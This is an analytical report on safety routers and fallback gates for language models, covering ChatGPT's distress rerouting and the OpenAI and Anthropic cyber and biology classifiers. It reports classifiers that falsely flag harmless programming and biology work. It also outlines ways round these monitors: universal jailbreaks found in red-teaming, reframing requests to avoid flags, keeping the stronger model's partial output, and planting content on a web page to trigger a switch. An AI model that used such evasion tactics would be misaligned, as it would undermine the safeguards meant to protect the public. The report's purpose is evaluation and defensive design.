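The remaining gate used a weak, cheap model, Command-R-plus. Alone, the model did harm in 5.9% of scenarios and completed 30% of tasks. With the gate, harm fell to 0.3% and task completion rose to 71%. This gate was clearly worth having, but like the other 12, it had the same harm rate as the fallback model used alone. So none of the gates made the service safer than using the fallback for every request. They could save money, but even that was uncertain, because six of the 13 cost more than the mix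 of fixed models they had beaten.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the study

In their preprint, Bhatti and Vaddina list void and superseded experiments and failed predictions alongside the successful ones. They also retract an earlier claim that the router's predictions pointed the wrong way on the requests it switched, because that result came from comparing the router with a hindsight baseline.

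The study is recent, and no independent group appears to have replicated it or replied to it. The code and result files are available only on request. The researchers registered their predictions in their own log, without an outside time stamp. They used language models to help write the analysis code, and an automated check traces the published numbers to the result files. A smaller flaw is that the vocabulary for the word-count features came from all requests, including the test requests. Correcting this lowers the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.642, which is not an important change.

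The data limit the conclusions more than the analysis does. The main result rests on seven categories of mostly short English requests, one of which strongly affects the hindsight advantage. AI judges supplied nearly all the harm labels. The routers are also simple, since almost all use a logistic regression for each model. The study doesn't rule out that a method that learns to compare models directly would do better on new categories.

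These weaknesses affect some of its claims more than others. Logically, choosing the baseline in hindsight can make the fixed model look better but never worse. The finding that this router settles on one model when categories are new was consistent under both judges. The exact size of the hindsight advantage on HELM is much less certain, and the other datasets give little reason to expect it elsewhere.

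### Tests with better results for routing

The largest body of evidence for routing concerns accuracy rather than safety. LLMRouterBench, by Li and colleagues, contains about 400,000 stored results from 33 models on 21 datasets, on subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. In a pool of 13 leading models, the best router was up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, GPT-5. A router could also match GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though it could send requests to GPT-5.

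Choosing the baseline in hindsight makes the 4% gain slightly conservative, if it has any effect. Bhatti and Vaddina found no hindsight advantage in the benchmark's pool of 20 small models, because one model was best on average across all datasets and the training data were enough to identify it. There was an advantage only when they chose a separate fixed model for each dataset. In pools of two models, it was then 0.3 points of accuracy under random splits and 2.6 points when the dataset was new. They had predicted that the advantage would be at least five times as large on new datasets for every pool size, but with all 20 models it rose only from 2.2 to 3.1 points.

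Li and colleagues split their data at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the test questions were always of kinds the routers had seen in training. The leading routers for the small models did about as well as a rule that uses the best model for each dataset. This suggests that these routers mainly learned to tell mathematics from code, much as the safety router learned to recognise copyright requests under random splits. On the hardest questions, which at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, the two routers the researchers examined picked a correct model 23% and 25% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

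Shihab and colleagues used separate data to choose their fixed model and still found small gains. With eight small open models, the best router on each of four benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the fixed model. On a test of 300 questions, 2.6 points is about eight questions. These gains are probably somewhat too high because they are the best results among many routers. None of the benchmarks measures harm.

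SafeRoute, by Lee and colleagues, used a large safety guard for only some of the examples and a small one for the rest. It did clearly better than the small guard alone and about as well as the large guard alone, while taking less computing time.

The most striking safety figure comes from *PrimeGuard* (2024), the instruction router by Manczak and colleagues. It separates the operator's instructions about what the model should do from those about what it must not do. According to Bhatti and Vaddina's summary, it cut the success rate of attacks from 100% to 8% without making the model less helpful. That would be a large improvement, but a service could get it without choosing between models.

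Bhatti and Vaddina also looked for other safety routing studies to rescore with a baseline chosen in advance, which would require the harm label for every model on every request. They searched preprints, GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found no study that had released this data, but they did not search Google Scholar or workshop proceedings.

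## ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a risk gate on ChatGPT users. It built the gate on the router in GPT-5, released that August, which was originally designed to choose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. These signals did not include harm labels, so the router had no direct way to learn which model was safer.

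### From a reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked.

By the end of the month, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o were complaining that other models were answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the system switches models message by message, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder pointed out, covers far more than acute distress. The destination was also less specific than before, and could be either a reasoning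 model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care in such contexts.

On 3 October, OpenAI switched the destination for sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, which it had updated to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI claimed in its *Model Release Notes* that Instant now handled these conversations "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking, and more quickly. The change applied when a user had selected a non-reasoning model or the Auto setting, which leaves the choice of model to the router. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a two-page OpenAI overview from the same month, describes the same arrangement.

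The gate could make a difference mainly for people using models other than GPT-5 Instant, such as GPT-4o. People already using GPT-5 Instant would get the same model whether or not the gate flagged their message.

### Evidence that the destination is safer

OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. It credits this to deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about the safety rules before it answers. The system card reports a test of resistance to manipulation, in which OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content and had an AI grader check the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The last column comes from the later addendum, which reports the same kind of test on the October version of Instant.

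| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-4o | Fast GPT-5 model, August | GPT-5 Thinking, August | GPT-5 Instant, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-violent crime | 6.3 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Violence | 4.5 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Sexual content | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Only the reasoning model was much safer than GPT-4o, with 87% to 98% fewer unsafe answers. The October version of Instant closed little of the gap. OpenAI claimed that Instant matched Thinking, but only for conversations about distress, and these figures suggest that Instant did not match Thinking on jailbreaks. A conversation can involve both, for example when someone in crisis asks for self-harm methods under the pretext of writing a novel, but none of the four categories covers self-harm.

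For people in distress, most of whom are not trying to trick a chatbot, a more relevant danger is that it agrees with their false beliefs, such as that a neighbour is reading their thoughts. In OpenAI's test of this behaviour, known as sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and GPT-5 Thinking 0.040, where lower is better. The fast model, which is not a reasoning model, therefore achieved almost nine tenths of GPT-5 Thinking's improvement over GPT-4o. On this measure, moving people away from GPT-4o matters much more than which GPT-5 model the gate sends them to.

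The August version of Instant scored 27% on the psychosis test described earlier, which OpenAI created only after launching that version. If GPT-5 Thinking did much better, rerouting may have prevented many bad answers in September. But the addendum has no scores for Thinking, so outsiders can't check whether it was the right model to reroute to, or verify the claim that Instant later caught up with it.

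### What the 65–80% figure measures

The best-known result from this period concerns a model update rather than the router. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 27 October 2025) reports that responses falling short of OpenAI's standards had become 65% to 80% less frequent. OpenAI credits this to the model update of 3 October, which more than 170 mental health experts had worked on. The post lists rerouting as a separate measure, alongside crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks.

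| Subject | Fewer poor responses in real traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | Fewer poor responses than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Responses rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 507 |

The figures from real traffic don't fully separate the effect of the model update from that of rerouting. For self-harm, OpenAI credits the reduction to the improved model and "additional safeguards", which could include rerouting. It also doesn't explain how it counted rerouted conversations. If GPT-5 Thinking was already answering some of the hardest messages in September, the baseline would have been better than Instant alone would have produced, and the update would look less effective than it was. If the later traffic included people the gate had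 moved off GPT-4o, the update could look more effective than it was.

No published figure isolates the router's own effect. The clinicians' comparison comes closest, because it covers the switch that the gate made for GPT-4o users after 3 October. It shows how much a switch helps but not how often the gate makes one when it should. If the gate catches a share q of the messages that GPT-4o would have handled badly, and switching removes a share r of the bad responses to those messages, then

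$$\text{reduction in bad responses} = q \cdot r$$

For self-harm, r is 0.52 if the messages resemble the clinicians' test cases. A gate that caught 80% of the relevant messages would remove about 42% of the bad responses, and one that caught half would remove 26%. OpenAI hasn't published q. The value of r is also uncertain, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test and the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

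OpenAI could measure the effect of rerouting without leaving anyone in distress unprotected. For a sample of flagged messages, it could generate the answer the user's chosen model would have given, hide it from the user, and have clinicians compare it with the answer the user received. To estimate q, the clinicians would also have to rate a sample of messages that the gate did not flag.

### Users' objections

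Many complaints came from people who paid for access to a particular model. A user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* called the model picker "basically UI theater". TechRadar also noted that users could not turn off the switching or easily see when it happened.

Turley said that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. That helps only users who already suspect a switch, and they would have to keep asking because the system switches message by message. He also compared safety routing to how ChatGPT already sends difficult questions to a reasoning model. The mechanism is similar, but a user who chose GPT-4o for its manner loses more when another model answers. He gave no reason in his statement for not displaying a notice automatically. One possible reason is that a label such as "sensitive" could feel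 like a diagnosis, but the service could show the model's name without explaining the switch.

Users cannot disable the routing because it is part of OpenAI's safety measures, according to dev.ua, which relayed a report by Bleeping Computer. A reasonable argument for this is that some of the people most at risk are attached to the model the routing takes them away from, and would probably be among the first to turn the routing off. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* also mentions lawsuits over a teenager's suicide as part of the background. The argument is weaker for an adult who writes about a sad film, and heise found it unclear how sensitive a topic must be to trigger a switch.

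A gate that screens for something rare can be expected to reroute ordinary emotional talk too. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, if the gate were as accurate as the flag in the earlier false-alarm example, only about one in 23 of the messages it flagged would contain such signs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the real cases. A false alarm does little harm if the other model answers the question well.

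Some users report that ChatGPT doesn't switch back. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber describes getting stuck on a limited version of GPT-5 during long conversations, whatever model they selected. They say even an invented scenario about company politics triggered a switch. The subscriber suspected a bug. ChatGPT may also have flagged each new message because the earlier conversation still counted as sensitive, which would make a series of temporary switches feel permanent.

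### What users' own tests can show

Several users tried to work out how the gate behaves. The most detailed attempt, Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, identifies a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" as the one that receives flagged messages. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT to distinguish between its persona, "Nexus", and the underlying language model. Lex concludes that the gate flagged the message because the user was probing the AI's identity. The Decoder reports that others saw similar switches, and that a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to handle requests that might be illegal.

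These reports make it plausible that the gate fired on messages with no sign of distress. Turley's mention of a GPT-5 designed for sensitive contexts is also consistent with a special variant. But the reports are weak evidence about how the gate works. Outsiders see at most a message and the name of the model that answered it, not the detector's score or threshold, so Lex's explanation of the Nexus example is a guess about a single case. To test it, someone would need to send many versions of the message, with and without the persona, and compare how often each triggered a switch. Users are also more likely to publish messages that triggered a switch, so their collections don't show how common false alarms are. OpenAI was also still testing the system, so its behavior may have varied between accounts or from week to week.

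ChatGPT can also switch models for reasons unrelated to a message's content. It moves users to smaller models when they reach usage limits. In a 2026 forum thread about silent downgrades, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, OpenAI staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models based on account activity, but declined to give details. A user who gets an unexpected model usually can't tell why.

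### The system in late 2026

Nearly all the models involved in the rerouting are no longer available in ChatGPT. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March. This removed both the model that most of the complaints were about and the models OpenAI had named as destinations for rerouted conversations. It also removed much of the purpose of rerouting, whose main remaining task had been to move people from older models to one that OpenAI had trained to handle distress.

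By May 2026, OpenAI was describing a different approach in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which does not mention rerouting. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about worrying things a user has said in earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses these notes when a serious risk arises. The notes help with risks that build up over weeks, which a gate that looks only at the current conversation would miss. OpenAI reports that in its own tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. These results are for a fixed model given more information about the user.

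In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers GPT-5.6 Sol for both Instant and Thinking, with a slider for how long the model thinks, 9to5Mac reported. Switching from Instant to Thinking therefore no longer changed the model these users got. No public data show whether more thinking makes answers to people in distress safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the update's system card, gives safety scores only at the lowest thinking setting. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls this decline statistically significant but did not see more bad responses in its experiments with real users.

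On 14 September, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users, but it kept the safety switching that had been built on the same router. It wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". OpenAI didn't specify what triggers a switch or which model takes over, so the phrase could refer to flagged cybersecurity requests as well as to distress. It also didn't mention notifying users or letting them opt out. Its last public commitment on notice therefore dates from October 2025, when it said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asks.

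From 7 October 2026, paying users began to get GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, so a safety switch within that range would again change only how long the model thinks. For free users, the release notes announce GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* warns that older models may route requests automatically for safety.

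In mid-October, the GPT-6 help page still mentioned automatic switching for safety. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed the whole paragraph on automatic switching, including the mention of safety. The company may have ended the practice or simply shortened the page.

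## Rerouting of flagged cyber and biology requests at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have also used risk gates on requests about hacking and dangerous biology. These gates send flagged requests to a less capable model, so that even a harmful answer will be less useful to an attacker. ChatGPT's distress gate, by contrast, was meant to pass people to a model that would respond to them better.

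### A fallback that can help less

Suppose 1,000 attackers each ask for a way into a hospital's network. The figures are invented.

| | Agrees to help | Help leads to a break-in | Break-ins per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Fallback model | 5% | 4% | 2 |

The fallback model agrees to help more often than the strong model, but it is five times safer because its help rarely works. A yes-or-no harm label doesn't record whether the help works, so a router trained on such labels to predict failures would send these requests to the strong model.

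Anthropic makes this argument in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), describing the fallback as a capable model that "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". The argument works only for harms that take skill, since a weaker model can encourage a delusion or write an abusive message about as well as a strong one. The fallback also has to be weaker in the subject of the request, which a developer can check with capability tests.

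### OpenAI's fallback to GPT-5.2

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming work. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, a level in its safety framework for models that could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

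The monitor had two stages. A fast classifier first decided whether a text was about cybersecurity. If it was, a slower reasoning model sorted it into categories such as low-risk dual use (ordinary or educational security work), high-risk dual use (complex exploits or large-scale scanning) and harmful actions (working malware or stolen passwords). OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult test, the second stage caught 78% of the user prompts it should have flagged, and 37% of its flags were correct. If the two stages missed prompts independently, together they would catch about 70%. They probably catch a larger share in ordinary use, because the test included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. The share of correct flags could be higher or lower in ordinary use, because prompts are probably easier to classify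 but risky ones are much rarer.

The case for rerouting also depends on GPT-5.2 being less capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, and the evidence on that is mixed. In OpenAI's Cyber Range test, a model tries to carry out whole attacks on a simulated network, and it passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. The system card gives pass rates of 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the 47% appears to count four scenarios with no recorded result as failures. The first row below leaves out those four scenarios. The other rows come from Irregular, a security company that tested the models for OpenAI.

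| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Range, scenarios with results for both | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 53% | 53% |

On Irregular's tests, the fallback, GPT-5.2, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it replaced. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the results don't show that GPT-5.2 was better at hacking. But they put the size of the capability gap in doubt, and much of the benefit of rerouting depends on that gap. GPT-5.2 Thinking also followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly more consistently than GPT-5.3-Codex, so some of the benefit may have come from better behaviour.

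Testers found ways around the monitor before launch. In these tests, it blocked flagged content rather than rerouting it, and the models behind it were earlier ones. Over 1,375 hours, red-teamers (people paid to attack a system) found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six sample requests OpenAI had given them. In a second campaign of 2,151 hours, testers found 132 confirmed cases of harmful content that the monitor let through. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a single-message universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI decided that these results should not delay the launch, partly because later checks on the account could still catch someone who got past the monitor.

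### Accounts, notices and false alarms

At first, OpenAI often rerouted whole accounts rather than single requests. Looking at accounts makes sense because OpenAI concluded from its analysis of past attacks that the most serious ones are long campaigns, and an attacker can split a campaign into steps that each look harmless. But an account-level false alarm is much worse for the user, because it sends all their harmless work to the weaker model. OpenAI said in February that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

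OpenAI also started rerouting requests before all users could see it happening. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes a company statement about plans to add rerouting notices to all its Codex programming tools. OpenAI wrote that a test version of its command-line program already showed them and that the other programs would follow within days. Until then, users could find out from the logs. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber noticed on 12 February that the model had become slower and "very different", and posted a log entry listing GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. They later wrote that it had happened again even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed the account, but it fits what OpenAI said about the notices.

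*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a personal blog post from April, collects users' reports of false alarms. One user was flagged while optimising a model for a machine-learning contest, and another while tidying up the interface of a video downloader. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), an August post on the same blog, collects similar complaints. Some users said that words such as "secrets" and "token" set off the classifier, and that a flag could carry over into unrelated sessions. Like the examples that ChatGPT users collected, these reports can't show how common false alarms are.

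The blog advises programmers to state a defensive purpose at the start of a request. If that makes a flag less likely, attackers can do the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone about to repair the code or someone about to attack it. No classifier can tell the two apart if the text is the same, so OpenAI chose to verify who was making the request.

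Under this programme, individuals could verify their identity on a website and companies could request access for a whole team. Verified users kept access to GPT-5.3-Codex for risky but legitimate work, though they could lose it if they often asked for help with harmful actions. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker might get through the vetting. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also held back full access through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model, because full access would have let people automate the model at scale.

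### What replaced rerouting for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

The title of a later forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, suggests that subscribers can no longer use either model in Codex, though some users in the thread thought the most expensive plan still included GPT-5.3-Codex.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced automatic rerouting with an additional check that can delay the answer. According to an OpenAI help page, the check runs when something in a request or an answer looks risky, and the user sees a message that it may take some time. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Where the option appears, a user who doesn't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't go through these checks. OpenAI says it will not silently switch models through this control.

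So the user now decides whether to use the weaker model, and the main protection is a check that can withhold the answer. OpenAI can presumably offer this choice safely because an attacker who picks Luna gets a less capable assistant. OpenAI still responds to risky requests at the account level, but more mildly than before. After an account sends many risky requests in a short time, the checks can run on everything it sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. This broader checking stops once the account's recent activity looks normal again.

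OpenAI's specialised security models have stricter rules in the API. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classed GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI suspends access and returns an error, with no fallback model. The suspension can cover a customer's whole organisation unless the customer labels each request with an identifier for its sender. In that case, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. For organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it can also reject individual requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

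Verified access now has two levels. According to the August blog post, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks such as penetration tests, and approval for Blue does not include it.

### Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of approved organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that looked for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's output to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

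Anthropic estimated at launch that the fallback would be used in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of requests could have been much lower, because a session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and each affected session had one flagged request, a 5% rate would mean one request in 400. The rate also differed greatly between users. Anthropic had deliberately set the biology classifier to flag almost everything on the subject, so a biologist might have met the fallback in nearly every session, while a tax adviser might never have met it. Anthropic said that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

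Anthropic's tests before launch went better than OpenAI's had in February, though the results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and testers differed. Participants in an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An unnamed external partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

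Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on a set of hacking tasks and reported that the classifiers kept it from making any progress. But the testers didn't try to evade the classifiers, and flagged requests were blocked, whereas for real users Opus 4.8 answers them. The test therefore doesn't show how far an attacker would get with the released system.

The company Artificial Analysis independently tested the complete system, with the fallback switched on. Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on an index of general capability, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. This suggests that the gate left much of the stronger model's advantage intact on ordinary tasks, but the index does not measure harm.

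### Who learns of a switch

Anthropic promised at launch to tell users about every fallback. Its own apps show a notice explaining the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

In other companies' products, the developer decides whether to show users which model answered. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide published on launch day, explain that if a classifier blocks a request before any text has reached the user, a streamed answer starts with the fallback model's words. They call this retry "invisible". The record of the finished response still names the model, but the developer has to look it up.

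The list of subjects has also grown. Neither the launch announcement nor the developers' guide mentioned work on AI itself. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists, among the requests meant to fall back visibly, a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as infrastructure for training across many machines. Visibility matters particularly here because an engineer who unknowingly received a weaker answer might blame their own design.

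### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to flag, with advice from outside experts, then retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback, which was now Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8.

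Some false alarms are hard to avoid in biology because the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse.

The 85% figure doesn't show how many of the eliminated fallbacks were false alarms. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks a day before the update, of which 60 were for requests that Anthropic wanted to keep from Fable 5. After the update there are 150. If the new classifier still catches all 60, the share of justified fallbacks has risen from 6% to 40%. If it misses half of them, the share is 20%, and the reduction is still 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate with the announcement.

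### The present rules

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had a separate set of fallbacks for each of its strongest models. The table combines Anthropic's rules for Fable with those in its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier AI models | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
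| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Opus 5 is a fallback for biology but a gated model for cybersecurity, because Anthropic chooses fallbacks by capability. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to carry out long biological research projects, but considers Opus 5's hacking skills worth restricting. The table will need revising as models improve. For example, Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it a biology gate like Fable's.

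Users can turn off "Switch models when a message is flagged" in the settings. Requests are still checked, but a flagged one then pauses the conversation instead of being rerouted, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. By default, the API refuses flagged requests instead of rerouting them. Developers can set up a fallback, but at launch they had to do so in every call.

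Unlike OpenAI with its distress gate, Anthropic can let users turn off rerouting at little risk, because flagged requests still don't get an answer from the restricted model.

After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If an application runs several AI agents at once, only the agent whose request was flagged changes models.

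At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. By September, it charged for those flagged by its biology, distillation or AI-development classifier, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Without a charge, an attacker could test thousands of wordings for free. Anthropic chose these three categories because they had the lowest false alarm rates, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier's rate was still higher.

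### Checks that continue after the request

These systems are only partly safety routers, because they make some decisions after an answer has begun. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. For example, a user might make a harmless request for Fable 5 to summarise a folder of old projects, the fourth of which contains code for breaking into a server. If the classifier flags that file, Opus 4.8 takes over. A stranger could also move a user's conversation to a weaker model, without breaking into anything, by putting such code on a web page that the model opens.

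A classifier can also fire while the model is writing. In the API, the fallback model then continues from the text Fable 5 has already produced. Bricken and colleagues present this as a convenience, since nothing the user has seen disappears. But an attacker also keeps whatever the stronger model wrote before the block, and the weaker model gets a start it could not have produced alone. If the classifier fires after one sentence of an attack plan, the attacker gains little, but if it fires after the difficult step, the fallback model may only have to fill in the rest.

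OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex read the user's prompts, the commands an agent issued and the text it wrote. Neither company has said what share of its fallbacks came from the prompt alone, so their overall fallback rates can't show how well a gate that saw only the prompt would work.

### What the published rates measure

Anthropic's figures show how often its gate fires, which is useful to know for anyone deciding whether to pay for Fable 5. The amount of harm prevented depends on other quantities. Let a be the number of harmful attempts, q the share that the gate catches, and u the chance that an attempt succeeds with the help of the strong model or the fallback. Then

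$$\text{harm prevented} = a \cdot q \cdot (u_{\text{strong}} - u_{\text{fallback}})$$

In the invented hospital example, there are 1,000 attempts (a), each with a 1% chance of success without rerouting and a 0.2% chance with it. A gate that catches 80% of the attempts prevents 6.4 of the ten break-ins. If the same gate also reroutes half a million harmless sessions, those sessions account for almost all of the published fallback rate. Anthropic could halve the rate by removing false alarms without changing the number of break-ins.

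The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that each attacker tries only once. Someone who gets a fallback can reword the request or go to another company's model. The jailbreak tests are therefore more informative about safety than the fallback rates, though they measure only q, and only for the attacks the testers thought of.

Anthropic is well placed to measure the rest because Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cyber gate. Testers could try the same attacks with Mythos 5, with Fable 5 and its fallback switched on, and with Opus 4.8 alone. Comparing the first two would show how much the gate prevents, and comparing the last two would show how much an attacker still gains from Fable 5 despite the gate, including from half-finished answers. No such comparison appears to be public for either company's models.

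## Checking the prompt compared with checking the answer

The gates at OpenAI and Anthropic combine checks on the request with checks on the answer. A router that reads only the request must predict a failure, but if it predicts well, the user gets a good answer from another model. An output filter reads the answer, so it can detect a failure even when the request was harmless. It can then only block the answer, replace it with a standard message, or have a model try again.

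### One hundred failures

Suppose a service answers 100,000 requests with one fixed model, which gives harmful answers to 100 of them. A router now sends 5,000 of the requests, including 60 of those 100, to a second model that gives half as many harmful answers on those 5,000. The second model gives 30 harmful answers and the fixed model still gives 40, so the total falls from 100 to 70.

If 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, an output filter that catches 90% of them leaves 10. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the good answers, it blocks 999 of them. If routing first reduces the harmful answers to 70, the same filter leaves 7.

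Let q be the share of failures that the router redirects, r the share of those that the second model avoids, and c the share of harmful answers that the filter catches. Then

$$\text{remaining failures} = 100\,(1-qr)(1-c)$$

The router alone does better than the filter alone only if qr is larger than c. Here qr is 0.3 and c is 0.9.

| Assumption changed | Router alone | Filter alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
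| None | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Second model never fails on the redirected requests | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Second model is no safer | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Router finds 14 of the 100 failures | 93 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Filter catches 50% | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| Filter catches 20% | 70 | 80 | 56 |

The fourth row shows what a router with an AUROC of 0.65 would achieve if it redirected the same number of requests and its scores followed bell curves of equal width. Bhatti and Vaddina measured an average AUROC of 0.65 on new kinds of request. All their requests were harmful, and a router would probably do better in ordinary traffic because it could first separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

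The last column assumes that the filter misses the same share of failures with or without the router. This may be wrong, because a harmless-looking request that the router misses may also lead to a harmless-looking answer that the filter misses. If all ten failures that the filter misses come from requests the router doesn't redirect, at least ten failures will remain with both in place. If all ten come from requests the router redirects, and the second model handles those safely, the total could fall to zero.

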